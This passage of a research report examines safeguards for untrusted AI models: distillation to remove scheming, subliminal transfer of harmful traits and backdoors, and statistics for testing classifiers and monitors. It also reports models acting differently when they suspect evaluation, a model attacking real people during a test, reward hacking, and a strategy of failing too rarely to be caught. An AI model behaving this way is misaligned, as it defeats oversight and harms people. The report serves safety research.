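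That miss rate may not hold after reinforcement learning against the same classifier. Training removes the harmful outputs that the classifier can detect, so it accepts most of those that remain. A second classifier, trained on separate data and never used as a reward, would be a better check.

Redwood's team came to doubt that it needed a safe generator. It had looked into training one by reinforcement learning and expected to need new algorithms designed for very high reliability. It then realised that a safe generator would mainly save computation, since the filter already provided the safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce a generator whose outputs pass the filter 99.9 percent of the time. If the classifier were an extra output of the generator, sharing its computation, filtering might add only about 0.1 percent to the computation required.

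The team had not built this combined model and later wrote that these questions were more subtle than it had thought. The combined design also has the same weakness as a probe if the generator is untrusted. The cost argument against distillation has become stronger since then, because classifiers in 2026 are cheap and distillation would save less.

### Distilling an untrusted teacher into a trusted student

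Distillation may also be a way to remove misalignment. In 2025, Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considered a developer whose strongest model might be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. The developer trains a weaker model, which it is confident is not scheming, on the strong model's work until the two are about equally capable. The aim is to remove misalignment rather than to reduce running costs, so the weaker model may be as large as the strong one.

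The student could be the teacher's own *base model*, the version trained only to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Redwood thinks it is a good assumption that base models not much more powerful than those of 2025 are not coherently misaligned.

This might work because the developer has much more control over the student's training data than it had over the teacher's. Suppose the teacher became capable through tasks on which it often exploited flaws in the scoring (reward hacking). The developer could not discard those attempts without losing the useful skills the model was also learning from them. Once the teacher is capable, the developer can train it to behave well on a chosen set of tasks, discard any attempts that still hack, and train the student on the others. If reward hacking led the teacher to scheme, the student might acquire the skills without the scheming.

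Distilling the results of reinforcement learning into a base model also takes much less computation than the original training, so a developer could try several versions. The saving is less certain for skills learned in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Redwood was unsure whether distillation could produce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computation.

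The plan has several ways to fail:

- The teacher's work may contain sabotage too subtle for the developer's checks to find.
- Harmless outputs may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure, with similar goals.
- Training any model to be this capable may tend to produce a schemer, whatever data the developer uses. Redwood calls this case "basically hopeless".

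Redwood also suggests that developers could look for the sabotage by questioning the student throughout training and leaving the examples they suspect most until late. The student starts out honest but too weak to understand the sabotage, and by the end it may understand but lie. In between, it may understand a suspicious example and still be willing to report it. This works only if bad examples are the only source of misalignment and the student can describe what it has noticed.

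Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) argues that the experiment could be useful whether or not misalignment transfers. The developer may get a misaligned student that is easier to catch than the teacher if it does, or a capable and harmless replacement if it does not. This is a good reason to try the experiment, but the developer still has to tell the two outcomes apart, and a student that schemes only in rare situations could look like the harmless replacement.

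A related method trains a teacher model to suppress a dangerous skill, then distils the teacher into a new student model, which is much harder to retrain in that skill. A comment on *Distillation robustifies unlearning* suggests that the teacher works much like a harm classifier that removes examples from the student's training data. If so, an explicit classifier might filter the data better.

### Subliminal learning

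Experiments since 2025 support the worry that harmless outputs can carry a teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect that year and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed their design closely:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal.
2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
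3. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student questions such as which animal it liked best.

When the animal was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training. Teacher and student were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The student reached 50 percent only when it saw the same standard opening instructions in training and testing. Without those instructions in testing, the figure was 13 percent.

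#### How a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also explained this mathematically for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, so their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference in outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The component of this change in the direction of Δ is proportional to η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even if the training data consists only of numbers.

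Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activations much as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, would. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why transfer between them is weaker.

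In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer does not require a shared starting model, although sharing one makes a large difference. Early work had suggested that it might be required. Tang et al. trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students that had learned from unbiased teachers. The table shows the results for pairs of Pythia models, which are small open language models. The last column covers only the students that were more likely to choose the target animal than any control was.

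| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of the target animal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row shows a weak effect, but one well above chance. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its finished text. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

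Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Most of these experiments involve small models and trivial preferences, so they do not show how strongly a frontier model would pass on a harmful goal.

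#### Why filtering the data may not be enough

Tang and colleagues also tested how the lists transmit the bias. They measured how often a biased teacher started its lists with each number, then had an unbiased model write lists and replaced its numbers with random draws at those frequencies. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer for Pythia and 5 to 36 percent for OLMo, another model family. A filter that reads one list at a time could not detect this kind of pattern, because the pattern exists only across the whole dataset.

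Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a case closer to a filtered system with an untrusted generator. They trained teachers to give harmful responses on narrow topics, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered ordinary requests, and another language model removed every response that looked harmful or incoherent. The researchers trained students from the same starting model on the remaining responses. The table shows how often coherent but harmful responses appeared in later tests of the Llama model on medicine and sport.

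| Model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students fine-tuned on filtered answers to ordinary requests | 57.6% |
| Students fine-tuned on answers to mathematics problems | 25.6% |

The filter therefore removed visible harm from the data without making the students safe. In another version with a Qwen model, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. Removing harmful answers before each training step did not reduce the transfer either. But well-behaved teachers could restore misaligned students almost to the original model's level, so a trustworthy teacher may matter more than a strict filter.

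A similar result holds for agents that use tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it plan safe tasks. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained three student models on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The students' individual rates ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, so the average is uncertain.

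Distillation itself caused part of that increase. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action 16.4 percent of the time, apparently because they had learned to act immediately. In a simulation where agents could investigate first, 33.9 percent of the biased students' runs ended in permanent destruction, compared with 11.2 percent for students of a teacher trained on reversible actions in the same format. The students still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything.

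Adding a language model to check the data did not help. The model removed 1 of 1,200 plans, and the new students were destructive 41.8 percent of the time. Dang and colleagues suspect that filtering might even create part of the signal, because it left no plans for some prompts. Selection alone can transmit a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that picks existing examples that a biased teacher agrees with, using no text from the teacher. An untrusted model that helps choose the training data may therefore influence the student without writing any of it.

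The evidence is mixed on whether a student model picks up behaviour that its teacher shows only in special circumstances, which would matter most if the teacher were scheming. In the deletion experiment, a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass this behaviour on, perhaps because the teacher had learned it less strongly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other work has transferred backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

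These results count against distilling a suspect model back into its own base model. That is the cheapest version of the plan, but the shared starting point makes subliminal transfer strongest. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of realistic training in which filtering out episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. A student from an unrelated model family would probably inherit less, but developers cannot assume it would inherit nothing, because some transfer occurs between different models. They can still test the student's behaviour and keep a classifier on its outputs.

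### A theorem about safe distillation

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* gives a mathematical result, framed as a game, about when a person could safely use an untrusted AI's copy of a trusted judge. The judge g, such as a careful person, answers yes or no to any question written as n bits, and the AI supplies the copy f. Both f and g belong to a known class of functions G. Each function in G has a description n² bits long and can be computed reasonably fast.

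1. Nature picks g from G and picks one critical input x* at random. The person knows neither.
2. The AI chooses f from G.
3. The person spends about n³ units of time examining f, asking g for answers and questioning the AI.
4. The person deploys f with a procedure that flags suspicious inputs. The procedure may still consult the AI, but not g.

The person wins if the procedure flags x* when f and g disagree there, and flags at most 1 percent of inputs when f is an exact copy and the AI has been honest. By the theorem, for large enough n, the person can win with probability above 98 percent, even if the AI has unlimited computing power and tries to make the person lose.

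#### The flagging rule

Before deployment, the person evaluates g on about n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of functions in G that match g on all of them. The AI states how many functions B contains and supports the count with an *interactive proof*, an exchange of random questions and answers that lets a person with little computing power catch a false claim almost every time.

For each new input x, the AI must then prove that more than 99 percent of the functions in B give the same answer as f. The person flags x if the AI says this is false or has ever failed a proof.

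The rule works because a function that is often wrong is very unlikely to match g on so many inputs. If it disagrees with g on at least 1/n of all inputs, it matches on all n³ random ones with probability at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n³) ≈ e^(−n²)

For large n, every function in B almost certainly agrees with g on all but at most 1/n of inputs. G contains at most 2^(n²) functions, so the chance that B contains any exception is at most about (2/e)^(n²).

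So, averaged over inputs, fewer than 1/n of the functions in B disagree with g. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 100/n of inputs have more than 1 percent of B disagreeing with g. A random x* is probably not one of those inputs. In that case, if f is wrong at x*, at most 1 percent of B shares its answer, so the AI cannot prove that 99 percent do, and the person flags x*. If f is an exact copy of g, an honest AI can prove this agreement on nearly every input.

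#### What the theorem assumes

Getting the 100/n in this argument down to 1 percent requires n to be 10,000, and the person must then query g a trillion times. Redwood could afford tens of thousands of human judgements. The theorem also assumes that the judge belongs to G, so human judgement about what is acceptable would need to have a fairly short description. The guarantee of few false alarms applies only to an exact copy, which distillation never produces in practice.

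The random choice of x* is a stronger assumption. A hostile AI would want to choose the critical input itself, and might look for one on which almost every function in B makes the same error, which the flagging rule would then accept. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a similar game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, where the attacker chooses the distribution of the critical input and the defender has no help from an AI. The theorem also covers only one bad input, although *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* suggests that extending it to several may be easy.

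Finally, the person needs the untrusted AI's help with every input after deployment. The simplest way for the AI to count B is to check up to 2^(n²) functions one by one, which no real computer could do. With that much help, the person would hardly need the copy, because the AI could directly prove which answer nearly all the functions in B give. The theorem shows that a person can check a much more powerful AI under these assumptions, but it does not yet provide a model that takes little compute and works without the AI.

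## Testing whether the system is safe and useful enough

Without a usable proof, developers have to test a filtered system before they rely on it. They need one measure of whether harm is rare enough to accept, and another of whether the system outperforms the trusted model by enough to justify running the strong model.

Developers should measure safety as the share of requests on which the whole system, including its fallback, does harm. To measure usefulness, they should have judges rate the system's answers to the same kind of requests without knowing which system wrote them. They should also take both measurements for the trusted model alone and for the unfiltered strong model. The table gives invented figures for the doctor's assistant.

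| System | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests | Requests that get a useful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 1 | 30% |
| Strong model, unfiltered | 1,000 | 90% |
| Strong model with filter and fallback | 20 | 78% |

The filtered system gives harmful answers one-fiftieth as often as the strong model and keeps 80 percent of the strong model's advantage in usefulness over the trusted model, since (78 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 0.8. But it still gives harmful answers 20 times as often as the trusted model. A hospital that accepts at most 10 harmful answers per 100,000 requests should use the trusted model instead of the filtered system, however useful the filtered system's plans are. A hospital that accepts 50 can consider both. Per 100,000 requests, the filtered system gives 48,000 more useful plans and 19 more harmful answers than the trusted model, so it is the better choice unless one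 harmful answer outweighs about 2,500 useful plans.

Comparing the system only with the unfiltered model is not enough. Ziegler pointed out to Filan that a classifier that rejected everything would score very well on safety. He also considers the quality of the final output a better measure than the false alarm rate, because it is closer to what the system is for. If the fallback is to give no answer, the comparison should include the harm of doing nothing, which Wu and colleagues found to be large in medicine.

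### Measuring usefulness with fewer judgements

Most of the 5,000 comparisons behind Redwood's quality score of 49.4 percent were unnecessary. *Redwood Research's current project* explains that if the classifier accepts the unfiltered continuation, both continuations are random draws from the accepted ones, so the expected score for that comparison is already known to be exactly 50 percent.

People therefore need to judge only the prompts on which the classifier rejects the unfiltered continuation. If r is the share of such prompts and w is the filtered system's score on them, the overall score is

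0.5 × (1 − r) + r × w

With r at about 25 percent, Redwood's overall score of 49.4 percent implies that w was about 48 percent, so people liked the replacement nearly as much as the original on prompts where the filter changed the output. An error in w shifts the overall score by only a quarter as much, so about 310 comparisons on these prompts would have given as precise a score as the 5,000 did.

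The choice of prompts has a larger effect on the result. Shlegeris estimated that fewer than 1 percent of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so a quality score on random excerpts mostly measures how the filter performs on easy cases. Testing on passages that led to an injury in the original story would show how it affects harder cases, such as fight scenes.

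### How many harmful examples a test needs

If a classifier's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n harmful examples is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3/n. If the classifier does catch all n, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n, and each miss raises this upper limit.

| Misses in n harmful examples | Highest plausible miss rate | Harmful examples needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
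|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Redwood's 2 misses in 2,447 give an estimated miss rate of 1 in 1,224, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 390, about three times the estimate. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would have needed at least 30,000 snippets containing injuries. Only 2.4 percent of ordinary continuations contained an injury, so finding that many would have taken about 1.2 million snippets and, at two labels each, about 2.5 million labels. The team collected two labels for each of 100,033 snippets, and Ziegler told Filan that even this was expensive.

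Comparing two good classifiers takes even more examples. Ziegler and colleagues note that their best and worst versions differed by a single miss. If miss rates were near Redwood's and each classifier were tested on a separate sample, a tester would need roughly 58,000 injuries per classifier to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one misses half as many as the other.

Random testing is close to hopeless for ruling out a catastrophe that must never happen. If a developer wants a 99 percent chance that a system gets through N uses without a catastrophe, the failure rate per use must be below about 0.01/N. Showing this takes about 300N tests without a failure, so a system that will handle a million requests would need about 300 million tests.

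A misaligned model could exploit this gap. Ziegler described a model that fails at random, but so rarely that it will probably pass its tests and then fail at some point in its much longer use. If such a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have a 1 percent chance of catching it. Over 100 million requests, it would fail about 100 times.

#### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

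*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The tester samples from a second model that gives harmful answers much more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model. The average weight across all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the tested model's chance of giving a harmful answer.

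Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the second model does so half the time. If the second model raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, each has a weight of 2 in a million, and a few hundred samples give a good estimate. Plain sampling would need millions of attempts to find a handful of cases. But if the second model never writes one kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves out that kind, and the samples won't show that it is missing. The method also relies on a judge that recognises harm.

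Jones and colleagues' forecasts deal with the variety of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) summarises their approach: testers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour under repeated sampling, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows as the number of prompts increases. The forecast works if the worst prompts in deployment continue the pattern among the worst test prompts. It would not predict a failure with a separate cause, such as a model that misbehaves only after a particular date.

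### When nearly every alarm is false

The share of requests that are harmful in real use affects usefulness as well as safety. Suppose one request in a million is harmful and the classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent, about the rate at which Anthropic's cascade refused real traffic. In a million requests, the classifier would flag about 500 harmless requests and, at best, the harmful one, so about 0.2 percent of its flags would be correct. If half the requests in a test set were harmful and the same classifier caught them all, 99.95 percent of its flags would be correct. Developers should therefore report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and calculate the share of correct flags for the traffic they expect.

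The burden of 500 false alarms depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a slightly weaker model, 500 users get somewhat worse answers for each harmful request the system stops. If a person reviews every flag, a service with 100 million requests a day would have about 50,000 flags to review daily. At two minutes each, that is full-time work for more than 200 people.

Anthropic met the problem on a large scale when it searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search, which covered about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flags. The search was possible because the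 first stage took little compute and the second was automated. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, so the scan also tested the search method. By the reasoning above, finding all four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. The wide scan is good evidence that such incidents are very rare in these records, but four examples are too few to show that no others remain.

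A poor filter can also look good when harm is rare. If only one request in a million would lead to harm without a filter, a classifier that misses half of the harmful cases still leaves just one harmful result in two million requests. That rate is low mostly because harmful requests are rare. If attackers arrive and harmful requests become 1,000 times as common, harmful results will too.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

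If developers try many thresholds on the same examples and keep the best, that threshold's result is partly luck, as it is for a value of β chosen the same way. Several recent methods correct for this. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies one to language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

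The user chooses α, the highest acceptable share of verdicts that disagree with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the method fails to keep to it. The method then sets the threshold in four steps:

1. It collects about 500 cases with human verdicts.
2. It starts with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
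3. It calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count, at confidence 1 − δ.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step, and keeps the last value before this upper limit exceeds α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10 percent. At one threshold, the judge gives 200 verdicts and 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6 percent and the upper limit is about 8.8 percent, so the method continues. At the next threshold, 20 of 250 verdicts are wrong. The observed rate is 8 percent, but the upper limit is about 10.7 percent, so the method goes back to the previous threshold. Because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it needs no further correction for testing several thresholds.

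On a dataset of summaries, the method met a target of 90 percent agreement in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, which is about the rate set by δ. It gave a verdict on 55.7 percent of cases. Without the correction, choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed error met the target, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, succeeded in only 47.5 percent of splits and covered about as many cases.

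The same procedure could set a harm classifier's threshold, using the miss rate in place of disagreement, but it would still need the sample sizes above. If the classifier misses none of 500 harmful examples, the procedure can guarantee with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.6 percent. That is 60 times the 1 in 10,000 that a developer might want.

#### When the guarantee fails

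The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the cases seen in use are drawn independently from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating on conversations from one set of chatbots and testing on conversations from others. The method still met its target in more than 90 percent of splits, though it covered slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging for a developer who replaces one ordinary model with another, but it isn't evidence that the method would work against users who search for what the classifier misses, or with an untrusted model that behaves differently after testing.

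The failure can be large even without an adversary. The probe alarms, for example, produced nearly twice the permitted share of false alarms on AI agents. Conformal Policy Control's guarantee also depends on future requests resembling past ones. Both guarantees are averages, so they can hide failures on a rare subject.

The guarantee also requires fresh calibration data. If developers adjust the classifier after seeing the calibration results and then rerun the procedure on the same cases, the stated confidence no longer applies.

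### Redwood's adversarial tests

Random tests mostly contain easy cases, so Redwood also measured how long people took to find an injury that its classifier would accept. It compared the first version with one trained on failures people had already found, an approach called *adversarial training*. The table gives average minutes per failure, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
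|---|---|---|
| With a tool that helped people edit the text | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

A larger test with the tool also found that the time doubled. Each day for 14 days, the team gave each contractor one of two classifier versions at random, without saying which. Other contractors checked that each supposed failure described an injury. On ordinary continuations, the two versions missed equally few injuries, so testing on these alone would have shown no difference.

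Ziegler justified the measure to Filan by imagining that the generator itself was trying to get something past the filter, and asking how hard that would be. By that standard, the final version was better but still far from safe. People using the tool would find about 230 failures in it in 100 hours of work, compared with about 460 in the first version. Most examples that got past the final version also got past the earlier ones, so the training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

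#### The retraction

Redwood Research first presented these results optimistically, but four months later, in September 2022, it wrote that the tone had been too positive and added, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." Failures still appeared even in random samples. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing."

The classifier still missed some injuries that would be obvious to any reader. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a character dies suddenly and graphically. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, below even the strict threshold of 0.18 percent.

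Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement was specific to the test. The classifier may have learned to flag text in the style that contractors produced with the tool, without getting any better at recognising injuries. The later testers worked in much the same way as the people who had written the training examples, so such a classifier would look more robust than it was.

The way the team collected examples contributed to this. The team told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few examples of the worst failures. Many contractors also reused a few simple tactics. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools. More frequent updates might have blocked each tactic early and forced contractors to try others.

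The classifier was also too small to learn much from the roughly 6,000 examples. With a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99 percent of a held-out set of these examples harmless, although most contained an injury. Redwood did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have produced a better result. The retraction does show that a developer needs to test a system using different methods from those used in training and, if possible, different people.

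Ziegler would also now define failure more broadly in training than in testing. Redwood counted ambiguous injuries as failures in both, so the final test result depended on borderline sentences. If the test used a narrow definition of catastrophe and training used a wider one that surrounds it, the classifier could make mistakes near the edge of the wider definition without letting through anything that meets the narrow one.

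Testers still measure time to failure. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. That is much more than Redwood's doubling, although the targets and testers differed. The experts still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

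### Why error-finding methods stop working as tests

Searching for failures by hand is slow, so developers would like an automatic way to find a classifier's mistakes. Shlegeris argues that any such method could also improve the classifier. If a method can detect texts the classifier has probably misjudged, the system can run it on every output during deployment and reject the ones it flags.

For example, a developer might look for texts that the classifier accepts but a second model flags as dangerous. People label those texts and find many errors. But if the second model detects dangers that the classifier misses, the system could reject whatever either model rejects. It would then make fewer of those errors, and the developer would no longer find them with this search. The same is true of searching among texts accepted after a long run of rejections.

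Shlegeris allows one exception: labeling texts that the classifier only just accepts. If its scores are accurate and the threshold is 1 percent, a text with a score of 0.9 percent is nine times as likely to be an error as a text with a score of 0.1 percent. Using this fact in the live system would mean lowering the threshold, which also rejects more harmless outputs.

Running several models on every output may take too much computation in regular use but be feasible for a test. Shlegeris suggests distilling their combined judgement into one model. Redwood had people label texts on which several of its classifiers disagreed, which was a better use of their time than labelling random texts.

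An automatic search therefore mainly finds errors that developers could fix by building the search into the system. Once they do, a clean result from that search is weak evidence about the errors that remain. An independent test needs information that the system does not have when it decides, such as careful human judgement, the later consequences of an action, or far more computation than the system can use. Ziegler encountered this problem with automated attacks. After software had altered a violent passage, only a person could confirm that it still described an injury, because a model that could do so reliably would have been a better classifier.

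### Models that recognise tests

All these measurements assume that the untrusted model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this *evaluation invariance* and argues that it matters more than whether the model notices the test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about how the behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell how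 far to adjust the other safety results.

Developers can measure the change directly by running the same task with and without a notice that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. The notice reduced Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. A developer who ran only the version with the notice would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it tentative, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

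Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but bad behaviour still counts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model attempted a cyberattack on real people during one of AISI's tests. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

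A fixed classifier makes a filtered system easier to test because it gives the same text the same score in a test and in use. Developers can measure its miss rate on harmful outputs from another source, even if the untrusted model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. But that rate may be lower than the miss rate on the untrusted model's own harmful outputs, since Iyengar found that miss rates vary greatly with the model that wrote the outputs.

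Developers can also review a random sample of outputs from real use. This finds harm only after it has happened, and it requires equally large samples. If another model does the reviewing, the count will be too low because that model misses some harmful outputs. AISI used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and reported its counts as lower bounds. If a reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful outputs, 40 detected cases imply about 50 real ones. This correction is probably too small when the miss rate comes from examples people found by hand, because those tend to be the easiest to notice.

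## How much weaker than the model its checker can be

The harmful outputs that are hardest to find may be those that only a stronger model could recognise. This is a problem for the whole approach, since people usually trust a checker because it is weak. Developers are nevertheless giving more decisions to limited checkers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, found 523 public software projects that had adopted a new kind of fast decision model by late November 2026, about ten weeks after the first one appeared. These models return a choice or a probability instead of text, and developers use them to approve actions, route requests and screen content.

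### Where checking is easier than producing

The usual defence of weak checkers is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example of this "verification asymmetry".

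Mathematical proof is the clearest case of a checker that can be much weaker than the model. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, could not find a difficult proof itself, but it can check one from any source by testing every step against fixed rules. A misaligned model gains nothing from being cleverer than Lean, because each step either follows from the rules or does not. However, Lean covers little of what people want from AI. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it cannot process even all mathematical proofs. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

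A long plan whose effects appear later is much harder to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes a complex plan to cut a company's costs and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Every step may look sensible, and the harm may appear only after the company has followed the plan for months. A checker would have to predict how clients and staff will respond, which may be as hard as writing the plan. Ball and colleagues think that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

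The doctor's prescription falls between these cases. A simple checker can compare the dose with a table for patients with failing kidneys, but it may take weeks to find out whether the whole plan suits someone with six other prescriptions.

### How accuracy changes with the gap

Designers have no fixed ratio for deciding how weak a checker can be. Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct answer. The models recognised right answers more readily on easy problems. Their success at catching wrong answers depended much more on which model had written them, and stronger models' errors were harder to detect.

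As a checker, GPT-4o sometimes improved results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did when the answers came from strong models or the problems were very easy or very hard. A designer may do better to change the generator than to strengthen the checker. When GPT-4o checked both Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.7 percent. A somewhat weaker generator may therefore lose little usefulness if the checker can catch more of its mistakes.

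These were honest mistakes, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used four games to study checkers whose opponents were trying to beat them. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, calculated here from people's comparisons of the models' answers. A lead of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the checker is 400 points weaker.

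| Game | The checker's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Checker | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Checker | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Checker | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would win half the debates, so 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing. All four figures are far too low for a safeguard against catastrophe. They are also rough, because the models were role-playing and people could often see the hidden faults easily. More encouragingly, stronger models were no more likely to get a working fault past the checker. They did better at hiding faults mainly because more of their altered programs worked.

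The estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. If the checker's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the checker wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the checker is 400 points below the model in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the game is even between equally able models, a direct check succeeds 9 percent of the time. An intermediate checker can split the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each step succeeds 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the checker instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, a direct check succeeds 50 percent of the time, and two steps both succeed 58 percent of the time (0.76²). Intermediate checkers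 therefore help only if the task favours the checker and each model that passes deserves trust.

#### Whether the gap is what matters

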